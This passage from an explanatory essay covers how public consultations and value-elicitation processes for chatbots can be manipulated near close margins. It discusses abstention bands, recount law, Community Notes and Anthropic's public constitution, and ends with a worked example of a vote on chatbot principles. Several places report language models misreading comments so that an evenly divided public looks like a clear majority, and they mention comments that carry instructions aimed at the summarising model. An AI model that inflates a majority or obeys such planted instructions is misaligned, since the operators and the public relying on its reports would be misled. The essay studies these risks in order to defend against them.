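| Highest acceptable chance of error | 40% | 2.5% |
| Expected loss from publishing now | About £500 | About £200,000 |

The city should change the chatbot's setting but shouldn't yet announce support for the sale. On the sale, it could abstain, at a cost of £50,000, or survey another 3,000 residents at £5 each. There is about a 37% chance that the result would still be too close after the survey, and the city would then pay for both the survey and abstaining. Including that and the remaining risk of error, the survey's expected cost is about £38,000, so it is better than abstaining immediately.

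If the sample had leaned toward keeping the park, the city could have published the result. Keeping the park by mistake only delays a sale, but selling it by mistake is expensive to undo. The range of results that calls for caution can therefore be wider on the side that favors selling.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. The 10% figure accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for fake participants or misread answers. A rough estimate is often enough, though. The city should publish the chatbot result for any *q* below 40% and hold back the park result for any *q* above 2.5%.

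### When a mistake near a tie costs little

The loss *L* may depend on how close opinion is. If 501 people in every 1,000 want one thing and 499 want another, choosing the less popular option overrules only two more people per 1,000 than choosing the more popular one. By this measure, errors matter least when opinion is close, which is also when they are most likely.

If the city's sample had split 500–500 and the city had tossed a coin to pick a side, it would on average have overruled about 13 more residents per 1,000 than if it had picked the side most residents preferred. With a 520–480 split, following the sample's majority would on average have overruled fewer than two more per 1,000. An operator who cares only about how many people get what they want therefore has little reason to abstain on close results.

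The argument is weaker if one side has much more at stake, because a count doesn't measure how much people care. It also fails if the result has a fixed consequence, such as the cost of buying back the park, or if officials will treat any majority as a mandate. A public body that asks people for their views also owes them an accurate report, even if either choice would satisfy about the same number of them.

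### Recount laws as a precedent

The main argument for treating close results differently is that they combine several weaknesses: a few inputs can decide the outcome, audits need their largest samples, and language models sometimes report that an evenly divided group has a clear view.

Election law offers a precedent. Otis and Williams (2026) report in *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2025* that 27 US states and Washington, DC, automatically recount very close elections, though seven of the states do so only after an exact tie. The most common trigger is a margin of 0.5%, according to the government-relations firm MultiState.

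When a close result doesn't trigger an automatic recount, whether it gets checked depends on who asks and who can pay. Pennsylvania's automatic recounts cover only statewide races. When a candidate for its state legislature led by 28 votes in November 2026, voters had to petition for a recount (Walker, *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount*, 2026). That month, a US Senate race in Mississippi was too close to call. The state's law provides for neither automatic nor requested recounts (ABC News, *What to know about recounts in Mississippi*, 2026).

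Candidates also request recounts that have almost no chance of changing the result. A Colorado candidate paid $256,000 for a recount in 2022 after losing by 14 percentage points, and gained 13 votes. If participants in an AI consultation can demand a recheck, the operator may need to allow rechecks only when the result is fairly close. Anyone with evidence of fraud should still be able to ask for an investigation, whatever the margin.

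Recounts rarely change the winner. Otis and Williams counted 7,437 statewide general elections from 2000 to 2025. Of these, 37 had full recounts, and three of those recounts changed the winner. In all three, the original lead was below 0.06% of the votes for the top two candidates. In Vermont's 2006 race for state auditor, for example, a 137-vote lead became a 102-vote defeat. The average recount changed the margin by 0.03%, and Otis and Williams recommend automatic recounts at margins of 0.1% or less.

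A narrow recount trigger saves money but misses some errors. Arizona raised its trigger from 0.1% to 0.5%, and two statewide races in 2022 went to recounts that the old trigger wouldn't have required. FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*, an earlier edition of the same report, notes that neither recount changed the outcome or shifted the votes meaningfully. But MultiState reports that during one of them, officials discovered a county had failed to count 507 ballots, and the winner's lead fell from 511 votes to 280. That recount was useful if a check is meant to find faults in the process as well as wrong winners.

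The 0.1% figure is too small for an AI consultation, where it would mean a lead of two votes among 2,000 comments. Suppose an AI misreads 2% of the comments, or 40 of them. If its mistakes favor each side equally often, the reported lead will be within about 25 votes of the true one 95% of the time. If every mistake favors the same side, the lead will be off by 80 votes. A sensible trigger would therefore be a lead of about 1.3% of the comments if the operator can rule out one-sided errors, and up to 4% if not.

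Election law is a precedent for checking close results but not for leaving them undecided, because the candidate with more votes after a recount wins, even by a single vote.

### How abstention favors existing policy

An *abstention band* is a range of margins within which the system does not declare a result. For example, if 1,000 people vote on a change, the system might abstain unless one side leads by at least 60 votes. *Majority decisions based on difference of votes* (2001) studies rules like this, which require an option to lead by a fixed number of votes to win.

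A band favors existing policy if that policy continues whenever there is no result, even though the band applies the same rule to both options. Out of 1,000 votes, the change needs 530, while the existing policy survives with 471. Suppose 53% of a large population supports the change, and the 1,000 voters are a random sample. Under plain majority rule, the change fails about 3% of the time. With the band, it fails about 49% of the time, nearly always because the system abstains.

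*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents May's theorem that, with two options, simple majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and is *positively responsive*, meaning that one extra supporter is enough to break a tie. The band gives up positive responsiveness, because an extra supporter usually changes nothing inside it.

The operator can reduce this bias by choosing what happens after an abstention, so that existing policy doesn't win automatically. For example, a close vote might lead to a six-month trial of the change, or to a council vote by a fixed date. But whoever designs the fallback has considerable power over evenly divided questions.

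### Abstaining on the questions people care about

Public opinion is often most evenly divided on subjects that people feel strongly about. If a system abstains whenever a result is close, it will publish results only on topics where most people already agree. People who took part in the other consultations will have given their time without getting an answer, and readers may not realize that those questions were asked.

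Community Notes, a program on the social network X, is a large aggregator that usually abstains. Volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The system publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. It estimates each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's bias × note's bias)

The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their politics. The system publishes a note if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.4 and its estimated bias is between −0.5 and 0.5. Otherwise the note stays hidden from ordinary users.

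*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most of a post's viewers had probably already seen it.

In a simulation with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, X's published algorithm held back at least 30% of the helpful notes in realistic conditions, even when every rater was honest. The algorithm's mistakes could be counted because the true helpfulness of every note was set in advance.

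The simulation then included a group of dishonest raters who marked down helpful notes from one political side. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the system published almost none of the targeted helpful notes. The share of targeted notes it published fell from about 20% to 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. In the most vulnerable simulated population, 5% of raters were enough to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

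The dishonest raters only had to keep accurate notes below the threshold, not get false ones published. X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but a large enough group changes those decisions, so its members appear reliable. In a separate test, raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, and this filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of all raters.

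These are simulations, and nobody knows how many real raters behave this way. They also involve hundreds of dishonest raters, far more than a handful of strategic contributors. Still, they suggest that it would be useful to track how often a system abstains on proposals from each side. A sudden rise for one side could indicate coordinated blocking. The operator has to classify the proposals without relying on the algorithm, because the attack also distorts its estimates of bias.

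### How a band moves the weak point

A band also changes which populations a small group can influence. The table gives the chance that a count of 1,000 random votes falls within ten votes of a tipping point, where the result changes.

| True support for the change | Plain majority | Abstain below a lead of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27% | 10% |
| 53% | 5% | 27% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 60% | Under 1 in a billion | Under 1 in 10,000 |

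When support is 53%, the expected lead is 60 votes, which is well away from a tie but exactly at the edge of the band. The band therefore makes manipulation harder when the population is evenly divided, but easier when it has a small majority.

Suppose ten people who want to block the change add their votes against it. At 53% support, they turn a win into a tie or a defeat about 3% of the time under plain majority rule, and into an abstention about 12% of the time with the band. With the band, they only need to push the lead below 60, not persuade anyone that most people oppose the change.

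The band makes it harder for an attacker to reverse the verdict. If the honest count is 530–470 in favor, they need 61 extra votes to make the opponents win under plain majority rule, but 120 to get past the band. An operator who fears wrongly announcing opposition much more than announcing no result may consider the band worthwhile.

A band can also reward misreporting. In an ordinary vote between two options, nobody can gain by voting for the option they like less. A band adds a third outcome, no result, and someone who prefers that to either verdict may gain by lying. For example, an official who wants to keep control of a decision might most want the public vote to be inconclusive, but slightly prefer the change to a rejection. If the change leads by exactly 60, this official can prevent a result by voting against it. People who rank "no result" between the two verdicts still have no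 reason to lie.

Some rules also require a minimum turnout, which opponents can exploit by staying away. *Majority decisions based on difference of votes* describes a variant that avoids this by requiring the winning option to have both a lead and a minimum number of votes, which doesn't depend on how many opponents take part. Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, argues that requiring support from a majority of everyone eligible similarly protects majorities from strategic minorities. This is practical in a committee, but no proposal could pass in a public survey that only one person in ten answers.

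It is also unclear whether language models can apply a band reliably. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested models with only one majority threshold and left higher thresholds to future work. Until someone tests this, the operator should use ordinary software to count the positions and apply the threshold, then give the result to the model that writes the statement.

### Checks that leave the result in place

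When a result is close, the operator can check it more carefully but still let the leading option win unless the checks find enough errors or fake inputs to reverse the count. Suppose ten fake accounts cut a lead from 60 to 50, and 50 counts as close. They then trigger an investigation instead of an abstention. This removes most of the reward for making a result close and increases the chance of getting caught.

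A risk-limiting audit, which can catch errors in reading the inputs, uses a larger sample when the margin is smaller. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes audits as "smart recounts". It advises against reversing an election without a full count, because relying on a sample alone could replace a correct winner with a wrong one.

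Simpler triggers are easier to explain but less reliable. At the time of that study, Oregon checked 3%, 5% or 10% of precincts depending on the margin. Hall and colleagues point out that such tiers don't keep the risk of confirming a wrong winner below any chosen level.

Extra checks cost money and take time, and someone who benefits from delay may want to trigger them. A deadline limits the delay. Checks also can't resolve a real tie in opinion or reveal that a real participant accepted money to answer a certain way. Even so, triggering more checks is a better default than using an abstention band, because it addresses doubts about the count without changing how many votes an option needs. Abstention makes sense when doubt remains after checking and a mistake would do much more harm than delay.

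### Random checks at every margin

Checking inputs only when a result is close fails if an attack makes the result look decisive. In the UK vaping consultation, counting every response would have produced a majority of more than 80% against restrictions, far outside any recount trigger. The operator therefore needs to check some inputs regardless of the margin.

A few random checks are enough to detect an attack that produces a large share of the responses. The government classified about 76% of the vaping responses as fake. If an investigator could reliably recognize a fake, five randomly chosen responses would all look genuine less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if only ten of 1,000 responses are fake, even 60 random checks have only a 46% chance of including one. Random checks at every margin are therefore good at catching large attacks, but near ties need closer investigation because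 a small attack could decide the result.

People can also audit the reading of the inputs without relying on the reported margin. Rivest (2017), in *CLIPAUDIT*, proposes a polling audit in which readers stop when

a − b > β√(a + b)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of sampled items for the reported winner and loser, and β depends on the total number of items and the risk limit. For 2,000 comments and a 5% risk limit, β is about 2.7, so after 100 readings the audit could stop if the sample favored the reported winner by at least 64–36.

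CLIPAUDIT needs somewhat more readings than BRAVO when the reported margin is right. In Rivest's example of 50,000 ballots split 60–40, with a 10% risk limit, it took 143 readings on average, compared with 119 for BRAVO. But an exaggerated reported margin can force BRAVO into a full count and adds no work under CLIPAUDIT. An operator who suspects that the AI exaggerates majorities may prefer CLIPAUDIT despite the extra readings.

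### Hidden and random thresholds

If an operator uses a band, keeping the threshold secret would make it harder for attackers to aim for the edge. But secrecy also lets the operator move the threshold after seeing the result, and participants can't tell whether this happened. The threshold also becomes less secret with use. If the system publishes one result with a lead of 50 and withholds another with a lead of 40, anyone who can estimate those leads knows the threshold is between them.

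Announcing a fixed threshold in advance solves the problem of trust, but it also tells attackers what number to aim for. A compromise is to give a sealed copy of the threshold to an independent body, though this keeps it secret for only one consultation.

Another option is to draw the threshold at random, in public, after submissions close. If every number from 0 to 120 is equally likely, ten opposing votes have about an 8% chance of turning a win into an abstention for any honest lead between 10 and 120. With a fixed threshold of 60, those ten votes always succeed if the lead is between 60 and 68, and never do if it is larger. With a random threshold, even an attacker who knows the exact count cannot be sure that ten votes will work.

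The disadvantage of randomizing the threshold is that fairly clear results sometimes go undeclared. A lead of 100 votes would produce an abstention about one time in six, and the operator would find it hard to explain to the winning side why a different draw would have given them a result. When the threshold only triggers more checking, an attacker gains little by reaching it, so the operator can fix it in advance and publish it.

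### Results that change gradually

Under majority rule, one vote can move an option from certain defeat to certain victory. A gradual rule avoids this jump. For example, the operator could draw lots, with the chance of adopting a change rising steadily from 0% when opponents lead by 60 votes, to 50% at a tie, to 100% when supporters lead by 60. Each extra vote within this range would move the chance by less than one percentage point.

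A gradual rule can't eliminate a group's influence, because the chance of adoption has to rise from 0% to 100% somewhere between a large lead against the change and a large lead for it. Majority rule puts the whole rise at one point, while a gradual rule spreads it over many. If opinion is evenly split, ten votes against the change reduce its chance of adoption by about 12 percentage points under majority rule and about 8 under the gradual rule. If 53% support the change, the same votes reduce it by about 3 points under majority rule and 5 under the gradual rule.

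The gradual rule also chooses the less popular option more often. With 53% true support, the change would fail about 11% of the time, compared with 3% under majority rule. Widening the range would reduce the effect of each vote, but the less popular option would win even more often. The draw also has to be public and final, or the operator could repeat it until the option they prefer wins.

Some decisions don't need a lottery because the outcome can be divided. A city can split a budget 53–47 between two projects, and a chatbot can give each of two acceptable answers in proportion to its support. In both cases, an extra vote has a small, predictable effect. A single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sell a park, can't be divided this way. Dividing a chatbot's answers may also be unacceptable if people expect it to answer the same question the same way for everyone.

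A written summary can change gradually too if it reports the numbers. One extra vote in 1,000 barely changes "53% in favor, 47% against". Phrases such as "a narrow majority" and "strong support" create new thresholds where a single vote can change the wording, and a language model may place those thresholds inconsistently. But publishing the numbers can reward misreporting. A person who supports a change but wants officials to proceed cautiously might vote against it, hoping it passes by a smaller margin.

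## Designing the collection of people's values

Decisions that designers make before anyone takes part largely determine how easily a few people can manipulate the result. In *value elicitation*, designers collect people's values to decide how an AI system should behave, so one manipulated result can affect millions of conversations.

### How Anthropic gathered a public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and a research organization called the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to choose rules for a chatbot. The rules were for *Constitutional AI*, a training method in which a language model compares pairs of responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution. These comparisons replace many of those that human labelers would otherwise make. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional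 AI*, describe these steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. Screening questions admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam.
2. The organizers wrote 21 example statements, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible."
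3. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements in Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
4. Moderators reworded some statements and removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not meet. This left 275.
5. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, then scored each statement by its support in both groups.
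6. The organizers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.
7. Three people merged similar statements. The organizers then reworded the results as instructions that begin "Choose the response that", which produced a constitution of 75 principles.

The score in the fifth step, *group-aware consensus*, multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723, which a statement can reach with about 85% support in both groups.

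The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well at math and language.

### Where a few votes could have mattered

Huang and colleagues report no organized manipulation, but several steps could have let a small group sway the results. Each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes on average, including roughly 49 from the smaller opinion group. Suppose 87% of each group agreed with a statement, giving it a score of 0.76. Three more "disagree" votes from the smaller group would push it below the cutoff. Even if everyone voted honestly, the score of a statement near the cutoff would typically shift by about 0.05 depending on who happened to vote on it.

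Many statements were probably that close, since the median score was 0.70. Because the organizers wanted exactly 95 ideas, removing one made room for another. So a participant could gain by voting against a statement they mildly liked in order to help one they liked more.

Participants could also vote on as many statements as they wished, so anyone who voted on all 275 had seven or eight times as much influence as the average participant. Someone could have submitted one idea in many wordings, hoping that several would survive moderation and give the idea extra weight in training. Merging similar statements prevented this, but gave the people who merged them some power over the result.

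### Who takes part

Inviting a random sample and checking identities make it harder for an organized group to flood the process. The main drawback is that the designer has to decide who is eligible. Anthropic's screening questions improved the quality of the submissions but excluded adults who knew little about AI, although chatbots may affect them too. Baum points out that designers can manipulate a result by giving a say only to their allies. Publishing the eligibility rules before voting starts makes this easier to detect.

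The designer should also control how many votes each person casts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings on Community Notes and is much more politically polarized than other contributors. When the researchers reran the algorithm with different sets of raters, the results were unstable.

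Giving each participant the same number of randomly chosen statements to vote on prevents enthusiasts from outvoting everyone else and makes it harder to target one statement. But people who know a subject well may never see the statements they could judge best.

### A separate vote beside each comment

If participants only write comments, the operator has to rely on a model to interpret what they want. A separate vote on each principle produces a tally with a measurable margin. The operator can also easily test the model by comparing its label for each comment with the commenter's vote. An instruction hidden in a comment may still affect a model's summary, but it can't change anyone else's vote.

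Voting takes participants more time, and they can't give an answer like "yes, but only for adults". A "pass" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that someone has no preference or didn't understand the statement. Group-aware consensus measures only the share who agree, so a pass lowers a statement's score as much as a disagreement does. A principle that few people care about will therefore fail even if nobody objects to it.

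### Who writes the options

Letting participants propose statements limits the organizers' control over the agenda, but it also lets strategic contributors submit misleading statements or near-copies. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports that it instead selected the prompts and generated the responses in advance, then asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of several prompts and explain their choices. Participants couldn't submit their own options, but OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

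A compromise is to let one random group propose statements and have another vote on them, so the people who propose a statement can't also vote for it. The designer has to recruit two groups, and someone still has to remove duplicates between the rounds. Publishing every original statement beside its edited version would let participants check that work.

### Counting by fixed code

Ordinary software should count the votes. A language model trained to count before it writes is harder to manipulate than one without that training, but simple code doesn't miscount and anyone can rerun it. The code's main limitation is that it can't recognize when two differently worded statements express the same idea.

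Merging statements by hand is also a problem because nobody has voted on the new wording. Anthropic's organizers combined "AI should be easily understandable" with a statement that answers should be clear and concise, but someone who wanted understandable answers might have preferred longer ones.

The code also needs a rule for which statements pass. If each statement has to reach a fixed level of support, each gets a separate yes-or-no vote. Participants then can't gain by voting against one acceptable statement to make room for another, provided their view of each statement doesn't depend on which others pass. But the designer can't predict how long the constitution will be. Anthropic's organizers matched the length of their constitution to that of the existing one, partly to reduce the risk that training would go wrong.

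A model can suggest rules without deciding which ones are adopted. In one version of OpenAI's process, a reasoning model read participants' rankings and explanations and proposed changes to the company's written rules. A separate step tested whether each change brought the rules closer to the participants' rankings. A misleading explanation could influence what the model proposed, but the proposal would still have to fit the rankings. OpenAI staff then decided which changes to adopt.

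### Approving the final text

Participants can catch mistakes in merging and rewording if they vote on the finished principles. Huang and colleagues describe no such vote, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants.

People should also see how a principle changes the system's behavior. The public constitution includes the instruction "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the other model wrote one. Participants who didn't want a frightening chatbot may not have meant to stop it from writing scary stories on request.

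A vote between the new constitution and the existing one has two outcomes, so nobody who cares only about which one wins can gain by lying. But if a rejection leaves the company's own rules in place, a company that prefers them benefits from a poor draft. A second round also costs money, and people with a strong agenda may be more likely to return for it. Voting on each principle separately gives participants more control but takes longer.

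### What to publish

Anthropic published the final principles in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The researchers also released anonymized data and the code they used, which let outsiders recalculate the scores, search for pivotal votes and try other cutoffs.

They can also check for inconsistencies. The paper reports 1,002 participants, for example, but its two opinion groups contain 708 and 386 people, or 1,094 in total. The reported average of 34 votes per person also fits 1,094 better.

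Publishing the data can compromise privacy, because a person's comments may identify them even without a name. It can also show an attacker which principles were close to the cutoff and might be worth targeting next time. The designer can reduce these risks by announcing the counting rules before voting starts, releasing the votes only after voting ends, and removing identifying details from comments.

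### Rules that require support from opposing groups

Majority support wasn't enough for a statement to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public constitution as a kind of majority rule. If 95% of the group of 708 and 30% of the group of 386 had agreed with a statement, it would have had 72% support overall but a group-aware consensus score of only 0.29. Group-aware consensus is a *bridging rule*, which favors options supported by people who usually disagree.

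A simpler bridging rule, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks each statement by its support in the group that supports it least. Unlike group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' levels of support, this score doesn't fall just because the software identifies more groups. If 85% of every group agrees with a statement, its max-min score is 0.85 however many groups there are, but its group-aware consensus is 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three.

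Community Notes places raters' viewpoints on a continuous scale instead of sorting people into groups. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains that an earlier version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were favorable, and that researchers found coordinated raters could exploit this rule.

Bridging rules make some attacks harder and others easier. Suppose a population has one group of 700 people and another of 300. The table compares a rule that requires 70% support overall with one that requires 70% support in each group, assuming that fake participants don't change how the software sorts the real ones into groups.

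| Attacker's goal | Fake votes needed under the overall rule | Fake votes needed under the bridging rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt a statement that 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support | 34 | 500, all in the smaller group |
| Block a statement that 85% of each group supports | 215 | 65, all in the smaller group |

The bridging rule makes it much harder to impose a statement that one group dislikes, but easier to block a statement that both groups like. The smaller group becomes the natural target, because each vote there has more effect.

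Attackers can exploit this by posing as members of the smaller group. Polis groups people by how they vote, so someone from the larger group could copy the smaller group's typical votes on most statements and then vote strategically on the one they care about. With groups of 708 and 386, one vote changes the smaller group's agreement rate by almost twice as much as it would change the larger group's. The copied votes also help statements that the attacker may dislike, but participants still have an incentive to misreport, even when they vote on each statement separately.

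The designer could instead define the groups by answers to separate questions, asked before participants see the statements. This prevents votes on the statements from changing the groups, but people can still answer the earlier questions falsely. Official records such as party registration are harder to fake, but using them means that participants give up some privacy and the designer assumes party is the division that matters.

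A coordinated group may already have exploited a bridging rule. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* reports that a group of X users worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes correcting accounts linked to the Conservative Party. The effort appears to have affected notes on 84 posts. It is unclear who was behind it.

Polarization makes this kind of blocking easier. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm was most robust when honest raters weren't polarized and chose notes without regard to political side. This is another reason to assign statements at random. But the dishonest raters in these simulations didn't disguise their viewpoints, so the results don't show how well posing as the other side would work.

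*Bridging Systems* (2023) lists resistance to strategic manipulation as an open question. According to *Gaming Consensus*, X, Meta, TikTok and Google now use bridging in fact-checking.

Bridging rules can also withhold accurate or useful statements without any manipulation. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false claim that a candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes in Los Angeles's June 2026 primary. Users submitted more than 50 notes correcting it, but none won enough support across viewpoints to appear.

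The public constitution left out two opposing statements because the groups did not agree on either. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The model therefore has to handle that conflict without direct guidance from the public. Bridging is a good choice when wrongly adopting a rule would do more harm than leaving it out. It is less useful when the system must do something either way, such as answer a political question or decline to.

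### When extreme proposals pay

Some consultations show participants a few representative positions instead of choosing a winner. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can reward exaggeration. In its example, 27 people each name a preferred room temperature. Nine prefer 11°C to 19°C, nine prefer 21°C to 29°C, and nine prefer 31°C to 39°C. Software then picks the three representative temperatures that minimize the sum of squared distances between each person's answer and the nearest one.

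If everyone is honest, the representatives are 15°C, 25°C and 35°C. Suppose the person who wants 32°C claims to want 55°C.

| That person's answer | Representative temperatures |
| --- | --- |
| 32°C (honest) | 15°C, 25°C, 35°C |
| 54°C | 15°C, 25.6°C, 38.25°C |
| 55°C | 17.86°C, 32.75°C, 55°C |

Squaring makes large distances count much more, so when the liar answers 55°C, the software gives that answer its own representative. That leaves two representatives for the other 26 people, and the middle of the three moves from 25°C to 32.75°C, close to what the liar really wants. If participants treat the middle position as a reasonable compromise, the lie may change their opinions too.

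Minimizing ordinary distances instead of squared ones gives 15°C, 25°C and 36°C after the same lie, so the liar gains nothing. Showing how many people each position represents also helps, since the three positions in the distorted result represent 14, 12 and 1 people.

Behrens and colleagues present the wider effect on public debate as a hypothesis, and their example doesn't show that real participants exaggerate this way. They suggest that human moderators and language models could create the same incentive to exaggerate. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to be slightly more careful with medical questions might demand that it refuse them all. If the model gives that demand its own paragraph, moderate caution may look like the middle position. The operator can test for this by replacing one moderate comment with an extreme one and checking whether the summary describes a different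 middle position. Because the effect can appear suddenly, as it did between 54°C and 55°C, the test should include several levels of exaggeration.

### Five hundred invitations and three principles

Suppose a company wants the public to help set its chatbot's default behavior. It sends single-use codes to 500 randomly chosen adults and asks them about three proposed principles:

- The chatbot should admit when it is unsure.
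- The chatbot should give its own opinion on political questions when users ask for it.
- The chatbot should recommend only certified software.

Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "no view" on each principle and write a reason. Their answers to 30 background questions divide them into two groups, of 250 and 150 people. The company announces in advance that a principle needs more "agree" than "disagree" votes, and at least 100 "agree" votes. All the figures in this example are invented.

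The company receives 409 submissions. The system rejects nine that reuse a code, which leaves 400 participants. Software counts the votes, and a language model separately labels the written reasons.

| Check | Admit uncertainty | Give political opinions | Recommend certified software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree–disagree–no view | 340–40–20 | 196–190–14 | 26–14–360 |
| "Agree" votes that must switch to erase the lead | 150 | 3 | 6 |
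| Extra "disagree" votes needed to erase the lead | 300 | 6 | 12 |
| Model's reading of the reasons, agree–disagree | 338–42 | 214–172 | 26–14 |
| Agreement in the less supportive group | 83% | 24% | 6% |

The principle on uncertainty passes every check. No small group could have reversed it, both opinion groups support it, and the model's few misreadings don't matter. The company drafts the principle, then tests how it affects the chatbot's answers.

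The vote on political opinions is almost tied, and there is about a 38% chance that most of the population leans the other way. The model misclassified 21 opposing reasons as supportive and 3 supportive ones as opposing, which made the near tie look like a 55–45 majority. Without the separate vote, the company would have had to read the reasons by hand to find these errors.

The company also finds two reasons that contain instructions to the model. It removes the instructions before asking for a summary but still counts the votes of the people who wrote those reasons. Since the votes came from valid codes and simple software counted them, a recount would probably find the same near tie. The company therefore reports that opinion is evenly divided and doesn't adopt the principle.

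The reasons suggest a possible compromise, since many people on both sides say that a chatbot should first explain the main positions. The company drafts a new principle that requires the chatbot to do this and to leave out its own opinion. Because the model may have misread participants' reasons again, the company plans another vote to check whether they accept the compromise.

The principle on certified software leads by 26 votes to 14, but 90% of participants have no view. Nine of the 26 supporters repeat a phrase from the website of a trade association that sells the certificates. They may be sincere, and the company has no grounds to remove their votes. Without the minimum of 100 "agree" votes, 6.5% of participants would have set a rule for everyone. A campaign would have to win over another 74 invited people to reach that minimum.

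The minimum keeps the company from adopting the principle by accident, but it doesn't explain why so few people care. The company therefore prepares two sample answers, one of which omits a free, popular program because it has no certificate.

In the second round, 340 of the 400 participants return. They see the final wording of each principle with examples of how it would change the chatbot's answers.

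| Principle | Agree | Disagree | No view | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit uncertainty | 301 | 27 | 12 | Adopt |
| Explain the main political positions without giving an opinion | 238 | 71 | 31 | Adopt |
| Recommend only certified software | 41 | 228 | 71 | Reject |

The political compromise would still have passed if all 60 missing participants had voted against it. The examples show that many participants had no view on the software principle because they hadn't realized what it would do. The company publishes both rounds of votes, every change in wording, and a summary of the reasons with identifying details removed. It also reports the near tie on the original question about political opinions, so that readers don't take support for the compromise as agreement on that question.

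### Keeping the reasons

One objection to this design is that organizations use language models to understand people's reasons, and counting votes throws those reasons away. A tally gives the same weight to a casual preference and a carefully argued one. It also can't show that someone would change their vote if the designer added an exception.

This is a good argument for collecting comments, but not for letting a model decide the result from them. In the example, the first vote was tied, and relying on the model's reading of the comments would have given the company a false majority. The comments helped the company write a better option, which people supported in the second vote.

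Models can also lose the nuance they are supposed to preserve. OpenAI compared its automated method with a researcher's own reading of the responses. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

Conitzer and colleagues note that open comments are natural to give and informative, but difficult to use directly in training. To keep more of what each person writes, they suggest that a model could convert each comment into that person's ratings of the possible responses, which an explicit voting rule could combine. An exception that someone mentions would then affect their ratings instead of being lost in a general summary. The operator could show participants their ratings and let them correct mistakes, though this would take more of their time and give them another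 chance to exaggerate.

Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that people should be able to trace claims in a written summary back to the original evidence and challenge how the summary represents them. If each claim links to the comments behind it, a participant can see when the summary reports their support but omits a condition they attached to it. The operator can then correct the text or put the condition to a vote.
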